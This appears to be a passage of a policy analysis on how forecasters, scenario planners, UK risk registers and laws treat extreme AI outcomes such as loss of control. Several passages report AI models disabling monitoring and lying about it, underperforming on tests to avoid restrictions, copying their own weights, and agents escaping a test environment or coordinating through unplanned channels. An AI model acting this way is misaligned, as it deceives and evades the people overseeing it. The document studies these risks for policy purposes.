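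The Government Office for Science gives two different rates of AI progress in the same document. According to its introduction, the length of task AI could complete rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. A later chapter on the evidence still gives a doubling time of seven months, which would have raised the length to only about 39 minutes over the same period. Officials warn that this measure covers a narrow set of tasks and that they did not simply extrapolate from it. Even so, a reader cannot tell which rate "progress continues" refers to.

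### Does a range that admits everything guide policy?

The OECD's scenarios range from AI much like that of 2025 to AI that broadly surpasses humans. It is hard to think of a path they leave out, other than AI getting worse. Calling such a wide range plausible can hardly be wrong, but it may not give ministers much information.

An invented example shows how much such a range can help. A government can make no plan, a modest plan or a full plan. The table lists the government's total losses for each choice under each OECD scenario, including the cost of the plan.

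| | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Modest plan | 2 | 2 | 5 | 60 |
| Full plan | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The modest plan beats no plan whenever the chance of acceleration is above about 5%, however the remaining probability is divided among the other scenarios. Ministers who accept that acceleration is a serious possibility can therefore choose the modest plan without agreeing on how likely acceleration is. The full plan beats the modest one only if the chance of acceleration is above roughly 33% to 38%, depending on how likely the other scenarios are. Ministers cannot decide whether to choose the more expensive full plan from a list of four plausible futures alone.

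The British recommendations of 2023 fit this pattern. The Government Office for Science identified a few actions that looked sensible in every scenario, such as reducing bias, teaching people to use AI and cooperating with other countries. Officials could have recommended all of these without imagining AGI. But the extreme scenario, Knife's Edge, added at least one specific idea that might otherwise have been missing: developers should design ways to recall and contain a dangerous model well before anyone needs them.

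A wide range of scenarios can also become more useful over time if officials remove those that events have ruled out. The British update encourages this with a question to departments about what they would measure to tell which future they were moving towards. It has no agreed thresholds for dropping a scenario, so each department has to decide for itself.

For its own study, the Department of Health and Social Care kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the three scenarios in which AI progress continues or accelerates. Its officials treated highly capable AI as a baseline assumption and reasoned that the important question for the health service was how Britain would use and govern it. This filter removed slow progress but kept the extreme case, Take-Off.

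Given the events of 2026, that was a reasonable judgement about capability, but it also removed "Open Frontier", where AI improves slowly and anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best. In that scenario, criminals and hostile states launch frequent attacks, and AI can run a cyber campaign lasting weeks. Take-Off has worse security overall, but its main threat comes from the leading AI system, and the notable developers have stopped releasing models for download. A hospital that had prepared carefully for much more powerful AI could still be unready for Open Frontier's attackers.

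## Did other forecasting methods do better on AI?

A department that uses scenarios must either keep or drop Open Frontier, but probabilistic forecasters can assign a probability to every future without excluding any. If those forecasters missed the same advances as scenario teams, a plausibility filter can't be the whole explanation.

### Long odds on things that happened

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier tournaments on world politics, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The Institute rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants didn't have to exclude futures that seemed implausible, but the organisers chose the 172 questions,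 so the tournament could still miss a discontinuity they hadn't thought of.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 questions that now have answers. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text), and a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

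| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes came from the same burst of progress in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Even a good forecaster will sometimes give a 10% chance to something that happens. But the difference between the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad result matters to a planner. If preparing is worthwhile only when the probability exceeds the cost divided by the loss averted (p > c/L), a planner using the superforecasters' estimate would prepare only if the loss was about 43 times the cost, compared with about 12 times using the experts'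 estimate.

Neither group was cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, so overall accuracy did not indicate which group would be less wrong about AI.

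One of the open questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%. A year later, British officials used a plausibility test to choose scenarios for 2030 and included AGI in two of their five main ones. They would have left it out if they had applied almost any probability cut-off to the superforecasters' estimate.

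### What AI researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers have covered abrupt change for more than a decade. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked how likely superintelligence was to follow human-level AI within two years and within thirty. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a repost of their paper, gives the median answers as 10% and 75%. So the respondents had considered a fast jump and thought it unlikely.

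The largest surveys come from AI Impacts and its academic partners. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so their results can be compared. In both 2016 and 2022, researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by about 2060. In October 2023, 14 months after the previous survey, that date was 13 years earlier, at 2047. Some of the change may reflect who answered, since the 2023 survey covered six leading publication venues and the 2022 survey only two.

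Answers also depend heavily on the wording. When the 2023 survey asked about full automation of every occupation instead of every task, the date for an even chance was 2116, 69 years later. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, so it's hard to see why the dates should be so far apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring.

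The worst miss was in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, 28 years earlier, and Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

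Other groups came closer but still thought it unlikely. According to Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, experts on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave it a 20% chance by 2030. Their question set a lower bar because it also counted AI that "substantially" assisted, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains. Todd, who is on the panel, gave 7% by the end of 2027.

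The experts' 20% is about what history alone would suggest. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. At 4% a year, the chance of another solution within five years is

1 − 0.96^5 = 18%

A forecaster who started from the record of human mathematicians would have reached roughly the experts' answer without considering how quickly the models were improving, though the match may be a coincidence.

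On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people gave AI a 26.5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem before 2030, with a median date of December 2035. The question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so the forecasts may reflect doubts about publication as much as doubts about AI's ability.

### A panel that answers every month

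The Institute's panel is meant to show whether people change their minds promptly, which surveys taken years apart can't do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts (including computer scientists, economists and policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

The panel considers extreme cases explicitly. One of its scenarios is "rapid" progress, in which AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Institute reported that experts gave this a 23% chance, but *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) points out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description at the end of 2030. Someone certain that progress will be slow might still answer 20%, expecting a fifth of the panel to misjudge it.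 In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal reports that the Institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The definition was strict. AI had to outperform a top-decile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median expert's view as an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Combining the numbers gives roughly

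0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039

The panel had changed its forecasts only slightly since the previous summer. On a ten-level scale of a technology's importance, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, experts raised their average forecast for AI in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Such a small change may have been sensible because, as most forecasters had predicted, AI had not yet had large effects on employment or economic growth.

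The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's tenth survey, in June and July 2026, which asked what would follow if rapid progress occurred. The median expert expected Americans to live to 95 on average in 2100, compared with 85 under slow progress. That is a rise of 16 years between 2023 and 2100, compared with 13 in the previous 77 years. Economic growth in rich countries would reach 5% a year in 2050, up from about 2% now, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Although the experts were assuming a discontinuity in capability, most of them still expected improvements like those of the twentieth century, but larger. They could be right, since hospitals and power stations take time to build.

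In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Scenario sets such as the British and OECD ones give no such probabilities.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check because the results are public. In August 2021, the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict several scores up to 2025. They expected the best model in June 2022 to get 12.7% on MATH, but it got 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. They overestimated progress on making image recognition resistant to deliberate tampering.

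A later group did much better. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people for their forecasts of AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
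| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The starting points for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include the scores that OpenAI announced for its o3 model in December 2024. The forecasters were mostly readers of AI Digest, and half of them thought AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They were therefore more willing than most people to expect fast progress, but they still underestimated revenue by almost half. This was partly because the starting figure was old and partly because many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple, when it grew nearly fivefold.

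The respondents erred in different directions on different questions. They overestimated the SWE-bench score, and they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true share. Their largest error was on Cybench, where Epoch AI found that some respondents had stressed how hard the test was instead of extending the existing trend.

Forecasts for 2026 were again too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI had scored 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

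### Extending the trend

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple program that extended the current trend on each question. The median of their answers was considerably more accurate, but it did not beat the program either. Many questions were about things that change slowly, which gave the program an advantage.

A better example is a forecast of AI's own forecasting ability. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend in AI systems' scores on ForecastBench, a test of predicting real events. It projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. The Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the likely match in July 2026, four months before the projected date and well inside the range.

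An analyst who extends a trend has to choose its shape. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. After four more years, a straight line gives 12%, and continued doubling gives 64%. Todd admits that he thought too much in straight lines in early 2025. He also set many forecasts about halfway between the slow trend from before 2024 and the faster one since, because he wasn't sure the faster trend would last.

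The panel may have made a similar mistake in April 2026. It forecast the length of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours. With about 8.4 months to go, the older doubling time of seven months gives

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) = 3.4 hours

and the newer one of 3.5 months gives 7.9 hours. The experts gave no sign of having done this sum, but their answer fits the older trend exactly. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

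Trend extrapolation can't predict every development, even when done well. A curve of benchmark scores does not show that an AI system might hide its goals, and before 2026 only one Millennium problem had been solved, which was too few to extrapolate from.

### Stories with dates in them

Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like", from August 2021, is a single year-by-year account of the next five years of AI, with no alternative scenarios. Some advances came sooner than Kokotajlo predicted. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's system Cicero finished in the top tenth of an online league in 2022.

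The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, drew on the story when choosing the factors for a set of AI scenarios. The team kept nine of its 25 initial factors. It dropped "discontinuous take-off", in which a company goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. The stated reason was that this would act mainly through another factor, the chance that AI has the wrong goals, so dropping it did not require judging it implausible. The resulting set of five scenarios, *The future of AI*, still includes an intelligence explosion, as well as a plateau in which progress stalls by late 2026.

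In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's second and bolder story, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe AI that automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. That was their single most likely year, but their median dates were later. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years 10%, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median falls in 2030.

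In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that by the end of 2025, progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. At that rate, an event predicted for 20 months after publication would take about 31 months. By July 2026, more data had raised the estimate to 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the predictions, while software benchmarks and AI's help with research were behind. They graded their own work, and the result depends on how they combined the measures. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories also gives 75% for 2025.

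The story predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was closer than most forecasts that left out such a path or gave it very little weight. Todd's comparison of forecasters gives a similar ranking. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected in six months generally took six to 18 months.

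There is a good reason not to copy the storytellers yet. Suppose 200 people each write a detailed story about AI, and each has a 2% chance of being mostly right. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^200 = 98%

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks bold public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a small sample, and the site picks "the loudest" predictions, but it records failures that readers tend to forget and that lists of successful forecasters leave out.

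*AI 2027* is less open to this objection than the 2021 story because it was famous before anyone knew whether its predictions would come true, so it wasn't picked out afterwards for being right. But it covers one technology over a few years, and the dates of its most dramatic predictions haven't arrived yet.

### How quickly forecasts changed

Scenario writers have also revised their forecasts most often. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a leading company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). In August, the same three forecasters moved their dates slightly earlier again and added new methods because they distrusted extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

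A much larger change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from METR's work on Anthropic that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. All of them now expect AI that could replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. The 1.7 figure is an estimate based largely on evidence that outsiders can't check, so the forecasters may have overreacted. If it is right, people who had written the best-known story about an intelligence explosion still gave its early stage far too low a probability.

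| Method | Did it state an extreme outcome? | Weight given | Speed of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Yes, where organisers wrote a question | AGI by 2030: 1% or 9% | None after October 2022 |
| Researcher surveys | Yes | Better than humans at every task by 2047: 50% | Six years, then about one |
| Expert panel | Yes | AGI by 2039: about 20% | Monthly surveys, small changes |
| Trend extrapolation | Only on the measure chosen | Usually one line, sometimes a range | With each new result |
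| *AI 2027* | Yes, as the main story | 2027 the most likely year | Every few months |

The weights aren't directly comparable because the outcomes and definitions differ, but the table is evidence that plausibility filters alone don't explain why scenarios left out AI discontinuities. Tournament forecasters and AI researchers were asked about extreme outcomes and could give any answer, yet they gave low probabilities or distant dates. Many seem to have expected AI progress to slow, or to have judged how hard tasks would be for AI by how hard they are for people. Scenario writers with the same beliefs would have found a breakthrough implausible whatever their instructions.

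Giving a scenario a low probability still has an advantage over leaving it out. A minister can multiply 2.3% by the size of the loss, and a forecaster can raise it to 10% when a new model does unexpectedly well. If a workshop excludes the scenario, they have no probability to use or revise.

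## What happens to extreme AI cases in official risk assessments?

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, gives probabilities for many of the disasters the government wants the country to prepare for. It came out a month after Take-Off, an official scenario in which an AI system that hides its goals gains control of critical infrastructure. A department can read Take-Off without acting on it, but the register is harder to ignore because emergency planners, businesses and charities use it to decide what to prepare for. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 also obliges councils and the emergency services to assess risks and plan for them, although the UK Government (2026) has called for views ahead of a review of the Act.

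### How the register scores a risk

Officials write a reasonable worst case for each risk. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". Officials can therefore exclude an extreme future at two stages, when they choose which risks to assess and when they set the worst case for each. Panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then challenge the result, partly to prevent groupthink.

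Each risk gets a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact:

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor |

Officials assess likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. They assess impact across seven kinds of harm, from deaths to damage to the international order, and the most severe consequences determine the score. In the 2023 register, a catastrophic risk meant more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons*.

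These rules fit floods better than they fit AI. Suppose there is a 0.4% chance each year that an AI system escapes control and does serious damage, though nobody intended it to. If officials class this as an accident, the chance over five years is

1 − 0.996^5 = 2.0%

and the likelihood score is 3. If they class it as malicious because the system itself is attacking something, the chance over two years is 0.8% and the score is 2.

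The bands at the ends of the scale also group very different risks together. If the 2023 impact bands still apply, a disaster that kills 2,000 people and one that kills ten million both score 5. With a likelihood of 0.1% each, they would sit in the same square of the register's chart, although the expected deaths are 2 and 10,000. A planner therefore can't calculate expected losses from the chart alone.

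The register includes events that have never happened. One of its most prominent entries is "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen nobody has identified yet. Officials give it a 5–25% chance within five years and assume that up to half the population could fall ill. They also include a total failure of the national electricity network, which they consider highly unlikely. Planners can count earlier pandemics, and engineers understand how a power grid collapses, but there is no record of disasters similar to loss of control over AI and no agreed mechanism for how it would happen.

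Officials often add risks to the register after related events. They added "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024, and an entry for an attack on water infrastructure after reports of cyber attacks on the water sector. They also revised the power-cut entry using lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. This is sensible, but risks that are added only after a first example enter the register late.

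### Where the register puts AI

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, when Tech Monitor reported that officials saw its implications as "spanning chronic and acute". A chronic risk wears down the economy, security or way of life over many years, while an acute risk is a sudden event that needs an emergency response. Since 2025, the government has treated AI as a chronic risk. That label fits biased decisions and lost jobs, but it fits Take-Off much less well because the danger in that scenario arrives quickly.

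The "chronic" label matters because officials don't score chronic risks by probability. They consider scoring less effective for long-running problems, so they describe possible futures instead. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 such risks. Its four pages on AI cover biased data, disinformation, cyber attacks, fraud, child abuse images, bioweapons and unemployment. The longer-term uncertainties they list are jobs and an AI arms race. They mention that AI may outpace safety measures, but not that a system might escape human control.

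The Government Office for Science, which developed the analysis with the Cabinet Office, had published "Knife's Edge", a scenario with a possibly deceptive AGI, three months before the UK Government released the analysis in July 2025. Ignorance therefore can't explain the scenario's absence, and the method allowed existing government scenarios to be reused. Someone may have judged it implausible or thought it belonged elsewhere, but the analysis doesn't give a reason.

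It contains conflicting advice for organisations that want to run their own workshops. Participants should begin with an exercise in which "nothing is rejected as too improbable". But if the discussion becomes very utopian or dystopian, the organiser should steer it back by asking about the other side, because the future will probably be a mixture of good and bad. That reasoning is usually right, but the advice could lead an organiser to soften the one scenario that was meant to be extreme.

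In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from the Cabinet Office, Jarvis (2026) replied that officials keep the register under review so that it has the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology already had loss-of-control scenarios in a separate AI Risk Register. The guide to the July edition lists no such scenario among the new entries or the most significant risks, and still classes AI as a chronic risk. Loss of control therefore seems to have no score of its own in the public register. Officials did not dismiss the idea, but they keep it in a specialist document that a county emergency planner is unlikely to see.

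AI can still affect the scores indirectly. Officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks make it worse, so they can raise the score for a cyber attack because AI helps the attackers. This accounts for AI as a tool but not as the source of the attack.

The government's best defence is that it prepares for consequences that many risks share. A hospital without power needs a generator whether a storm or an AI system caused the blackout. But an AI system, unlike a storm, might respond to attempts to stop it. If one were copying itself between data centres, somebody would need the authority to shut it down. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt AI deployment as one of ten gaps in Britain's safety framework.

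Officials would also need to agree on what they were scoring. Loss of control could mean anything from an agent that breaks out of a test for an afternoon to one that nobody can ever switch off, and the two would get very different scores. RAND, a research organisation the government commissioned to study the problem, recommended in July 2025 that governments and developers adopt a shared definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, according to the House of Lords Library.

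*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to have at least a 10% chance each of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued. In the register, those risks would score 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, the same as disease X. There is some reason to doubt the figures. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The study's examples of catastrophe also included a loss of $100 billion without any deaths, and its experts were judging harm in general, not harm to Britain.

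Central government can fund work on an extreme AI risk without scoring it or including it in the public register. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute all reported AI agents that had done things their operators did not intend. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament, described an agent that exploited an unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment, and hundreds of agents that coordinated over several days through an unplanned channel. The statement also announced £115 million in the defence investment plan for two new programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to respond to incidents with AI agents. Local planners and businesses depend much more on the register because they don't receive the specialist assessments.

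### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also commissioned a shared scientific assessment after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They had full control of the content but could not recommend specific policies.

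Bengio and colleagues include the extreme trajectories. Their account of AI in 2030 reproduces the OECD's four scenarios and treats all of them as plausible. It also gives a forecast for one kind of acceleration, in which AI makes as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance within the next few years, and superforecasters gave it 8%. Estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Bengio and colleagues conclude that planning for several scenarios is "essential".

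Their bar for including a risk is lower than the register's. They cover scientific, technical and economic evidence published before December 2025. Where a risk has not yet caused harm, they accept laboratory experiments, modelling and theoretical argument, and they warn that including a risk does not mean it is likely or severe. They can include risks more freely because adding a chapter does not require anyone to buy anything.

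Bengio and colleagues give loss of control its own section and define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They argue that it would require AI systems that are capable of undermining human control, tend to do so, and are deployed where they can do harm. In experiments, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated monitoring and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Some models scored worse than usual on tests after learning that high scores would restrict their release. One model copied to a new server what researchers had told it were its own code and weights.

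However, the models usually failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. They could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control and that experts disagreed widely about future systems. They also concluded that nobody had established how capable a system must be before the risk justifies compulsory safeguards.

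The three conditions also help to explain why officials find the risk hard to score. Suppose a planner gives a 50% chance that a system will be capable enough within five years, a 20% chance that such a system would try to escape control, and a 30% chance that it would have the access to succeed:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3%

That gives a likelihood score of 3. Halving each estimate lowers the figure to about 0.4% and the score to 2, while doubling each estimate raises the figure to 24% and the score to 4. Moderate disagreements about each step can therefore produce scores in three of the five bands. But the bands are also wide enough that officials could sometimes agree on a score while disagreeing about the probability. The forecasts of 8% and 20% for faster progress, for example, would both score 4.

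The section was soon out of date. At its evidence cutoff, AI could complete software tasks of about 2.5 hours with a 50% success rate, and long autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". By publication in February 2026, the task length had risen to 12 hours. That summer, operators left agents to work for hours or days with little human involvement. Narayan stressed that the incidents all happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that existing security practice would almost certainly have prevented them. The incidents were still evidence about several of the abilities the section lists, though they did not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control.

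### What the law counts as foreseeable

Companies face legal tests as well. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, name three legal texts that address loss of control: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

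- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyber attack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The last item extends the statute to loss of control, although this has not yet caused a disaster of that size. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage such risks, and must report to the state on risks from using models internally.

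SB 53 doesn't define "foreseeable", but California's courts have long used the word in negligence cases. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a case about a man hit by a car while in a telephone booth, the state's Supreme Court explained that a harm can be foreseeable without being more likely than not, if a reasonably thoughtful person would take it into account. If judges read SB 53 the same way, a risk could be foreseeable without a precedent. By 2026, governments and scientists had described in detail the possibility of a model evading control, so a company would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. A scenario that no department used could therefore still be evidence in court of what a developer should have considered.

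Other parts of the definition exclude more than "foreseeable" does. A company could treat a risk it considers remote as not "material." The definition also requires a single incident, which leaves out a slow loss of control in which people hand over one decision after another until they can't take them back. A financial crash caused by thousands of trading systems reacting to one another might also be excluded, if none of them committed a crime or evaded its user's control. The law as enacted also excludes any model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, however capable it is.

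The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly through "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. On its own, this wording might let a company omit a danger that most experts did not expect. But companies can also sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation for the most advanced general-purpose models, even if they find one of these risks far-fetched.

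Companies must also look for other systemic risks, using sources such as research, past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts. For each risk, they write scenarios of how it could come about, model the path to harm with up-to-date methods, and estimate its probability and severity. Then they decide whether the risk is acceptable by criteria they have set in advance. Each company chooses how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, so it could leave out an extreme version of loss of control at that stage. A danger that is not on the list of four goes through these steps only if the company first judges it to be a systemic risk.

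| | Is loss of control included? | Main test | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Risk Register | Apparently not as a scored risk | Worst plausible version within two or five years | Emergency planning |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Yes | Scientific evidence or argument | No policy recommendation |
| EU code of practice | Yes, by name | "Reasonably foreseeable", but automatic for four risks | Scenarios, modelling and an estimate |
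| SB 53 | Yes, by name | "Foreseeable and material", with a minimum harm | Published safety plans and reports to the state |

The two legal texts go further than the register in naming extreme AI risks. Legislators could name a risk without saying how likely it was, because they left that estimate to the companies. The companies have the most information about the models, but they also have a commercial reason to find the risk small.

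### The end of Global Trends

The United States has lost its best-known official publication on long-range foresight, the *Global Trends* series, which began in 1997. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote it. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports that the closure was part of a reorganisation that would leave her office, the ODNI, with about 1,300 staff, down from nearly 2,000 in February.

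A 2025 edition already existed in draft. Gabbard's office said the draft broke professional standards of analysis to spread a political agenda. But according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials told *The New York Times* that some of its contents, especially on climate change, had become an obstacle to the Trump administration's support for fossil fuels. In September 2026 ODNI was still listing the elimination of "politicized offices" among its achievements, which does not suggest that the series will return soon.

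This looks like Ansoff's power filter, in which people with authority suppress information that threatens their plans, though Gabbard's office would say the analysts were biased. AI did not cause the closure on either account, and better instructions about plausibility would not have saved the 2025 draft. The 2021 edition had mentioned runaway AI without building a scenario around it, and the draft may not have gone any further. But US intelligence analysts lost a regular public occasion to reconsider that choice, just as AI progress was speeding up.

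Paul Pillar, a former intelligence officer, defends the series in his column *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* and credits earlier editions with anticipating pandemics and increased migration. These are fair examples, but a series that describes many possible futures every four or five years will have some successes to choose from.

### Why officials ask for evidence

Officials have good reason to demand evidence before an extreme case creates duties or costs, because they have to answer for their decisions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. A minister who closes a data centre or delays a product needs reasons that opponents can check, and expert concern is a weak justification when experts disagree. The committee also found that Britain had not defined acceptable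 harms or set risk thresholds.

Money is also limited, and each of the 95 entries in the 2026 register needs somebody's time or budget. Officials use a reasonable worst case partly to keep preparations in proportion. If they listed every disaster that nobody could rule out, the list would have no obvious end. The UK Government used that standard in a 2023 paper, which found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI but added that many experts considered one highly unlikely. This summarised the evidence fairly but gave budget holders almost no guidance.

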